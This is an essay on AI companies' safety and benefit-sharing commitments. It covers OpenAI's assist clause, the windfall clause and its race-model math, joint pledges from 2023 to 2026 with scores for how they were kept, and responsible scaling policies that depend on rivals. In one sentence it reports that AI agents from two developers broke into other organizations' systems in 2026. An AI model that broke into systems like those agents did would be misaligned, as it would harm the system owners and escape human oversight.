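In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) listed five principles that guide OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He mentioned neither the Charter nor any promise to assist a rival. In the closest passage, he wrote that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could involve a delay that sets OpenAI back, but the company would continue to compete.

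Journalists treated the new text as the Charter's successor. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, wrote that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) also compared the two documents and found that the focus had moved from the long-term risks of AGI to AI's present effects on society. The next day, as Willison (2026) noted, a different AGI clause appeared to end. It would have cancelled Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, but it was part of a business deal and unrelated to the promise to help a rival.

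Desmarais was right that the promise is missing from the new principles, but OpenAI had not deleted it from the Charter. A copy of the Charter page from 24 June 2026 still includes the assist clause in full, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September. The page seems outdated, since it still describes the Charter as the strategy OpenAI refined "over the past two years" and says that OpenAI publishes most of its AI research "today". The clause may have survived because OpenAI means it, because the company agreed with California to publish the Charter, or because nobody has edited the page since 2018.

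In its *Public policy agenda* of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said that the five core principles in the newer list "shape how we build AI", and again left out the Charter. The principles don't contradict the Charter, since a company could follow all five and still assist a rival. But OpenAI hasn't explained how they relate in either the agenda or Altman's essay, and by September it had given little public sign of how it regards the assist clause. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment in its first annual report on the mission, due around the end of October 2026, and to describe what it has done to prepare.

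OpenAI's silence is harder to defend because Altman's fifth principle, "adaptability", promised that the company would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". If the new principles replaced the assist clause, OpenAI should have said so. If they didn't, OpenAI is still bound by its promise to step aside for a careful project that gets close first, but a rival deciding whether to slow down has no good way of knowing whether to believe that promise.

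## 2014–2026: the proposal to give away extreme profits

OpenAI's assist clause could require the company to drop out of the race. A company with a windfall clause could stay in and win, but it would have promised beforehand to give away a set share of its profits if they became extremely large.

Bostrom suggested the idea in *Superintelligence* in 2014 as a way for a company to follow his common good principle, that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Shareholders would keep profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and the company would share anything above it among everyone on Earth. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to the book, Bostrom thinks it helps to agree early, while nobody knows who will benefit most, but that early agreement is also hard because few people yet think the project matters.

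In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues turned the suggestion into a detailed proposal. They worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, as Bostrom did, and OpenAI was one of their funders. They were mainly worried about inequality and mass unemployment. Other researchers later worked out how the clause might affect a race between AI developers.

### How much a company would pay

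A company would sign a contract with a distributor, an organization that would receive the money and spend it for the general good. The company's annual payment would depend on its pre-tax profit as a share of world output, so the thresholds would rise as the world economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues give illustrative brackets. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. Here are the payments for an imagined company in a world whose output is $100 trillion.

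| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Company earning $500 billion | Company earning $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $4 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $0 | $400 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $4 billion | $409 billion |

The company would give away 0.8% of its profit in one case and 13.6% in the other. It would always keep at least half of each extra dollar, whereas under Bostrom's version its shareholders would gain nothing from profits above the ceiling.

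Large payments start once a company's profits reach 1% of world output, according to O'Keefe in the Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe*. The 1% rate below that threshold is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It is meant to get the company and the distributor used to the arrangement while little money is at stake. A company that has paid for years would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

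In 2018 Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing. The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output was about $117 trillion in 2025, which puts the lowest threshold at $117 billion. Alphabet earned roughly $159 billion before tax in 2025, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, earned roughly $141 billion in the year to January 2026. Alphabet would owe about $420 million and Nvidia about $240 million if they had signed.

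These are small sums for such companies, and Alphabet's profit would have to grow more than sevenfold to reach the 20% rate. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), the shorter version of the proposal, defines a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without fundamental breakthroughs in AI, and neither company has had one. Nvidia's profits also suggest a gap in the proposal, since a clause signed only by frontier developers would miss the money if most of it went to their suppliers.

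### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expected signing to improve a company's reputation with customers, staff and governments. They cite a study in which companies known for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor reputation, though AI researchers would probably not accept a discount close to that size. Their argument about governments is stronger. A company that earned trillions while millions of people lost their jobs would risk heavy taxes or nationalization, and a prior promise to share might make both less likely.

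The mining company Union Minière set a precedent of sorts in 1946. It had made so much money from uranium for the first atomic bombs that it feared nationalization, and it offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo a check for social welfare, worth at least $22 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

The promise was also supposed to be cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it earned that much, it would owe about $488 billion a year. Given the 1% chance and a discount rate of 10% a year, the promise would have cost about $650 million in 2019, only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

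This estimate depends heavily on the windfall being unlikely and far away. By the same method, a company that sees a 10% chance of reaching those profits in ten years would face an expected cost of about $170 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive. Developers whose leaders now talk about AGI within a few years would find it much harder to argue that the promise would cost little.

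The legal argument has the same weakness. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts expect corporate gifts to be reasonable and use the tax deduction limit of 10% of taxable income as a guide. A company paying 13.6% of its profit would exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options Facebook gave Zuckerberg in 2005, soon after investors valued the company at $100 million. He later made over $5.3 billion from them, but that doesn't make them excessive pay in hindsight. The comparison is fair for a company that signs early, but directors who expected a windfall soon would have to show shareholders a much larger benefit in return.

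### How sharing the prize could make a race safer

In the 2013 race model, losing is less bad for a team if the winner has to spend much of the prize on causes the losers also value. The runner-up then has less reason to skip precautions, and the leader can take more of them without being overtaken.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack added this to the model. Let τ be the share of the prize that every company pledges. Let w be how much a company dislikes the money going to the chosen causes, from 0 (as good as winning and keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The companies then behave as if their enmity, e, had fallen to

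$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau w}$$

In the earlier example with a capability gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the chance of disaster was 50%. Suppose w is 0.2 and both companies pledge five-ninths of the prize. Enmity effectively falls to 0.2, which is low enough for the leader to take full precautions. Although the leader gives away more than half its winnings, its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89 because it no longer runs a 50% risk of losing everything. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.71.

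To get this result, Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and that the winner pays what it promised. They also assume that companies can't earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that all the companies value the causes equally.

In the standard example, two companies have an enmity of 0.5 and don't yet know how capable either will be. Both do better by pledging the entire prize than by having no clause if w is at most about 0.4. Companies are more willing to pledge when the race is more dangerous. With five companies, the formula gives a limit of about 0.67, so they would sign even if they liked the causes less than a rival's victory.

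Companies can also sign once they know who is ahead. If the leader's safety without a clause would be s, and s is less than 1, there is a clause that benefits everyone as long as

$$w \leq \frac{1}{1+s}$$

This limit is never below 0.5, and Bova and colleagues conclude that companies that signed early would have no reason to leave midway. That seems too optimistic about the leader. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it would take full precautions anyway, so the clause costs it money and gives it no extra safety. In the standard example, where capabilities range from 0 to 2, the chance of such a lead is

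$$\left(1-\frac{0.5}{2}\right)^2 \approx 0.56$$

In more than half of these races, then, the leader would rather drop the clause. Signing before anyone knew who would lead might still have been wise, but the promise has to bind a company that later regrets signing.

### Evasion, enforcement and control of the money

A company could try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary, paying them out as dividends or selling its AI to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues have decent answers to all of these. The contract can count the whole group's profits, a company can't lawfully pay dividends out of money it owes, and the price of the AI would count as profit. It is harder to stop a company from spending money that would otherwise become profit, for example on ever larger data centers. Basing payments on the company's market value would help, but the company might then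 owe money in a year when it made a loss.

Enforcement is the more serious problem. A company earning more than 1% of world output would be among the most powerful organizations on Earth, and it could outspend the distributor in court or pressure lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor shares in the company and access to any AI that would help the company's lawyers. They admit they can't guarantee the rule of law in such a world. A later project, *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, was meant to test whether the promise would hold up in the courts of several countries, but its author shelved it in 2023 to work on other things.

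Investors might also prefer companies that haven't signed, which would put the more public-spirited developers at a disadvantage. The proposed remedy is to pay the distributor in shares and let the company sell new shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. Paying in shares changes little by itself, because existing shareholders give up the same value either way. A prior claim would reassure new investors, but a young company that sells most of its shares after signing could leave the distributor with very little. The all-or-nothing clause in Bova and colleagues' model avoids putting signatories at a disadvantage, but it lets any single company block the agreement.

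O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to be spent effectively, accountably and in ways the public considers legitimate, but they also suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign. Larks, in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause would mostly benefit the companies' managers, who would then have a reason to develop AI faster.

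The race model supports this worry. Suppose the winner chooses the causes, and a competitor would like funding them no better than letting the winner keep the money. Losing is then as bad for that competitor as it was without the clause, so it has as much reason as before to skip precautions. A clause meant to slow a race therefore needs a distributor that all the competitors trust.

Governments could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues would welcome a well-designed global tax as a replacement for the clause, but they expect national taxes to benefit mostly the citizens of the country where the winning developer is based. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way for cases where taxes prove insufficient.

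### What developers did instead

No developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. *Windfall clause*, an online reference entry last edited in May 2025, still calls it a "proposed mechanism". Several developers have made other arrangements for sharing their wealth or control, and OpenAI's came closest to a windfall clause.

OpenAI's 2019 cap limited first-round investors to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the investors' limits would go to the nonprofit. Like a windfall clause, the cap was a binding promise made before anyone knew whether the profits would come. But it depended on each investor's return, not on the size of the world economy, and the excess would have gone to OpenAI's own nonprofit. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it in less than four years.

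When OpenAI removed the cap in 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26% stake in exchange. It also has the right to more shares if the share price is over ten times higher after 15 years. A stake has the advantage of being valuable long before any windfall. Not For Private Gain put the value of the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026.

The stake would also yield more than the illustrative brackets in most cases. If OpenAI paid out all its profits, a 26% shareholder would receive more than a distributor under the brackets until profits passed about 13% of world output. However, the Foundation's percentage shrinks when OpenAI issues new shares to others. The public has also lost a great deal in the most extreme cases, where the old cap would have sent nearly everything to the nonprofit.

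So far the Foundation has moved slowly. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on work such as curing diseases and helping people whose jobs AI affects. Not For Private Gain points out that this is less than 1% of the Foundation's wealth, while American law would require a private foundation to spend about 5%.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust shares control of the company rather than its profits. The trust elects most of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They could appoint directors who favor giving profits away, but the arrangement sets no amount or trigger for doing so. The trust addresses the control of advanced AI, a problem that O'Keefe and colleagues left to others and that a windfall clause would not solve.

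Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. That is a higher rate than any in the illustrative brackets, but it applies only to the founders' own fortunes. If together they held a tenth of the company, they would be giving away 8% of its value, and the other shareholders would owe nothing. The founders can also choose the recipients. Amodei wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company would match their donations, which commits some of the company's own wealth.

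Google made a similar but smaller promise when it went public in 2004, pledging about 1% of its equity and profits to charitable work. The promise had no windfall threshold, so the company began to carry it out the next year.

More recent proposals would give the public a share through the state. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policies for governments to consider if AI severely disrupts the economy, including national wealth funds that own stakes in AI. OpenAI has since proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. It hasn't said whether its own 5% would come from new stock or from the Foundation's holding. If it came from the Foundation, a charity with a worldwide mission would be giving stock to a national government while OpenAI's other investors gave up nothing.

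A government stake would be easier to enforce than a windfall clause, because the state would own the shares before the company became rich. But it would benefit only one country, and a 5% stake is too small to change a race much. If both companies in the worked example pledged 5% of the prize instead of five-ninths, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to about 48%.

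## 2023–2026: commitments the companies signed together

Developers did not sign the windfall clause, but between 2023 and 2026 they signed four voluntary joint pledges on safety. Governments organized all four. Below is a breakdown of which of the five main developers signed each one, with Microsoft included for comparison.

| Company | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
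|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

### The White House commitments of 2023

President Biden's administration announced the first pledge on 21 July 2023 with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI, which Musk had announced nine days before the first signing, never joined.

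The companies made eight commitments. Among other things, they promised to have testers attack their models before release, protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. They also promised to share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for sharing it. Four of the companies announced the Frontier Model Forum within a week.

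The commitments had no deadlines, and nobody had the job of checking them. They were supposed to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but that didn't cancel the companies' promises.

The July commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. A company that trailed the leader could therefore keep releasing models that the commitments did not cover. This gap mattered because, in theoretical models of an AI race, the company that has fallen behind is the one most tempted to skip precautions. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

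### Scoring the 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the item described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count.

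The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six companies, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the others. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cutoff.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that doesn't match its company scores.) They did best on labeling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, but half of them got full credit because they made no models that generate audio or images. The other eight averaged 84%.

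The items on sharing information show how much depends on the wording.

| Item | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Join a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share information with government | 2 |

All 16 companies met the first item by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. A company could join without saying anything useful, so the perfect score is little evidence that they shared information about risks. Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that members did so there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the last item, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

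These scores measure disclosure better than they measure conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how would get zero, and it might have a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed description could help a thief. The companies had promised to report publicly under only one of the eight commitments. A company could also score too high, because a well-written policy earns a point even if the staff ignore it.

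The scoring also involved a lot of judgment. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 76%. Since companies met about half the items, two people who assigned points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Correcting for this gives

$$\frac{0.76-0.50}{1-0.50}\approx 0.52$$

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The whole team discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores, so a gap of a few points, like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, is not worth much. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large to explain this way.

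It is even harder to tell whether the promise changed what the companies did. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but companies that sell models have a commercial reason to do that anyway. The earliest signatories scored highest. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because their existing practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the scores mostly reflect which companies found it easy to sign.

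### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a much more demanding pledge, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The 16 original signatories included all five main developers, as well as Mistral AI of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Apple were not among them. On 7 February 2025, the British government added more organizations to its page for the commitments.

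Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. A company that can't keep the risks below its thresholds commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the archived copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This is the hardest promise in any of the four pledges.

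In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed in Seoul in 2024, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Stopping would be yielding, the most demanding grade of cooperation, and the text makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and judges whether a model has crossed them. The signatories also said they might change their approaches, provided they explained the changes publicly. Anthropic gave its reasons when it dropped the pause commitment from its own policy in February 2026, so it arguably followed the Seoul procedure while weakening the restraint the agreement was meant to secure.

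The text is weak on cooperation with rivals and sets no penalties for breaking the commitments. The companies promised to "work toward information sharing", without saying with whom or by when. They also promised to contribute to best practice and to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

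The main promise was unusually easy to check because it had a deadline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025, when 20 companies had signed. Ten came from the original 16 signatories, including all five main developers, although xAI's was a draft. Most companies kept the promise at least roughly on time, and those at the frontier did better than the rest. This count only measures whether a framework exists, so it would include one with thresholds no model could ever reach, or one the company didn't follow.

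The summit in France did nothing to close these gaps. In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, Olson describes its final statement as vague and focused on economic opportunity. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Olson that the summit should have turned the earlier voluntary commitments into requirements to test models before release and share the results.

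Tegmark's institute publishes its own report card, the AI Safety Index, to judge how good companies' safety practices are as well as whether they exist. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than today's.

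The index covers more than what the companies signed, so a low grade doesn't mean a broken promise. The institute sends companies a questionnaire, which yields some information they haven't published elsewhere, but they don't have to answer it. The graders also can't inspect laboratories. The institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, so it is likely to choose demanding criteria. Still, its ranking of the five main developers largely agrees with the one by Wang and colleagues, who used a different method and put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the lead and Meta behind (xAI hadn't signed).

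### Disputes over whether companies kept their word

One of the first disputes was about a promise made before the Seoul summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected to companies having to satisfy a different authority in every country. Both are reasonable arguments against making the promise, but Clark and Clegg raised them after the companies had received credit for it. The summit's published statement set no terms for access, so it is hard to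 call the delay a clear breach.

The clearest dispute about a release involves Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model at the time, which it released on 25 March 2025 and made free for anyone to use within days. Google had committed in 2023 and 2024 to report publicly on its models, but it published no safety report until mid-April, and critics found that one thin. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish a report when the model was generally available. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's institute.

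Google did publish its report, so at worst it kept the promise late. But calling a model "experimental" is a poor excuse for the delay when millions of people can use it. If a company can postpone its report with that label, the public gets the information only after it would have been most useful.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the safety report that usually came with its models. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so wouldn't get one. That defense is stronger than Google's because the 2023 commitments cover only models more powerful than those before them, but it lets OpenAI decide which of its own models the promise applies to.

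### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems in the summer of 2026, the heads of several companies asked for stricter federal oversight. The accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September was one page long. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists attendees who did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD.

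The Accord has four layers:

- Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should also stop it from hacking into systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

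Very little of the accord concerns cooperation with rivals. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could lead to a common minimum, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore both pass an audit while meeting very different standards. The list of layers also does not include a duty to warn a rival about a newly discovered danger.

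The accord's original text had no deadlines. The White House announced some after officials met the companies on 3 December, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| By | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
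| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance (a target) |

According to the White House statement, as quoted by The Standard, the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor if it names the auditor. The standards are much harder to check because they are internal, and each company could set its minimum at whatever it already does.

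### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, between the signing of the Accord and that meeting, President Macron hosted about 50 people in Paris and by video, including Altman and Amodei. They produced a longer document, the Paris call for AI safety and security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. xAI and Nvidia did not sign either, so the document lacked four of the six companies that had signed Trump's Accord six weeks earlier.

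Governments have published different lists of who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The call stayed open to new signatures, and all three extra countries had attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so they probably signed later, though that doesn't explain Sakana AI's absence from the Dutch list. Only the Dutch copy includes "verification" among the areas that urgently need results.

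By signing, developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, but did not agree on when to use them. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, overstated this as a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong. The developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

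The call also covers information sharing between rivals, but less firmly than the 2023 commitments did. Under its third heading, governments, researchers and developers say they are committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, and the text mentions serious cyber incidents and cases where people lose control of an AI. But in the detailed passage, the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, including those between AI companies, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. A company could meet that wording without ever warning a rival. This is disappointing, because warnings are among the easiest forms of cooperation.

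The call sets no deadlines or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc adds that the companies agreed on no shared limits for risk. One sentence could still matter because it commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. Where such standards exist, this mostly repeats a legal duty, but if the authorities have only recognized a voluntary standard, a company that ignored it would be breaking its promise.

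### Whether signing adds anything

The newsletter AI Central argues that the Accord requires nothing its signatories weren't already doing, and less than they had publicly demanded. It says every frontier developer already has safety teams, commissions outside evaluations and has its board oversee AI. The document is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and originally had no dates or consequences. AI Central thinks the companies gain from it anyway. If lawmakers later turn the four layers into law, which the Accord says may make sense, the signatories will already comply, while smaller competitors will have to pay to catch up.

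Much of this is persuasive, especially for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but it is less convincing as a claim about all six companies. AI Central doesn't go through them one by one, and Meta and xAI had poor grades in the AI Safety Index. It is also odd that the signatories needed until the end of December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor if they all already had the kind the Accord describes. The company that did the least before signing probably gives up the most.

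The case for the Accord is that a public promise can have legal force even if the document describes it as voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has long treated broken public promises as deception. In 2011 it charged Facebook with telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it, although nobody had forced Facebook to make that promise. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the settlement.

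To win a similar case over the Accord, the FTC would have to show that a company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that mattered to their decisions. This would be easy to show if a company told customers it had an independent auditor when it had none. It would be much harder to prove that a company had deceived anyone about controls it "should" have, or about a committee meeting it aimed to hold. Because the companies made the promise to the White House, the FTC would also have to connect it to something customers saw and relied on. A first offense usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company violates it.

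Enforcement also depends on who runs the FTC. When OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed, the agency was already investigating how they disclose incidents and contain their agents. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has called the companies' safety campaign a way to keep competitors out. He might be willing to punish a company for exaggerating how safe it is, but he seems less likely to press one to do more. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws, so the threat depends a little less on him.

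AI Central is mostly right about the text signed in September, and the consumer protection argument became stronger in December, when the companies accepted dates. But companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to promise less. The Seoul signatories committed not to develop a model they couldn't make safe. Two years later, when models were more capable and there was a record of real break-ins, five of the same companies signed a page listing what they "should" do.

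## 2023–2026: safety policies that depend on what rivals do

The Seoul commitments required each signatory to publish a frontier safety policy stating which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic had published the first such policy in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. By then, Google and OpenAI had also written clauses that tie their safeguards to what other companies do.

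### How a policy works

A policy starts with a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The policy pairs this threshold with safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. It also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and protects the model's weights from theft.

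Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the company's 2023 promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a safeguard is missing, a company that keeps such a promise may have to hold back a finished model or stop training the next one, which can cost it money.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the weapons threshold, so it switched on the stronger safeguards before releasing the model. But eight days before the release, it had narrowed the definition of those safeguards, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the classifiers, and that few employees could steal a model. That argument is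 reasonable, but a company that can loosen its own requirements days before it has to meet them has less reason to worry about falling short.

### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped that safety policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws, according to a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Dario Amodei calls the broader strategy a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and that they have to match its good practices to attract the best staff.

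Amodei gives an example from recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. In terms of the haulage table, this raises the payoff from being careful, because a careless company loses staff and perhaps customers.

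Amodei is not a neutral source. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise whatever practice they think it values, which could mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race toward both better safety practices and superintelligence. That is a bad bargain if the best practices are still far from adequate. His objection is strong because, by Amodei's account, a company in second place can still push others to improve their safety practices, though less strongly.

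### From a pause to a set of conditions

From the start, in 2023, Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

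In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the 2026 change from inside Anthropic, conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. According to a reader's comment on the piece, Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company and that outsiders should hold it to account. Few people who heard that from staff would have looked for an exception in the text.

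Before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic promised to pause unless a careless rival gave it a reason not to, but it now promises to delay only if certain facts about its rivals hold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists three situations in an appendix on competitors. The last row of this table follows from the appendix but does not appear in it.

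| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
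| Strong evidence that one competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| No clear lead, and at least one competitor is careless or secretive | No promise to delay |

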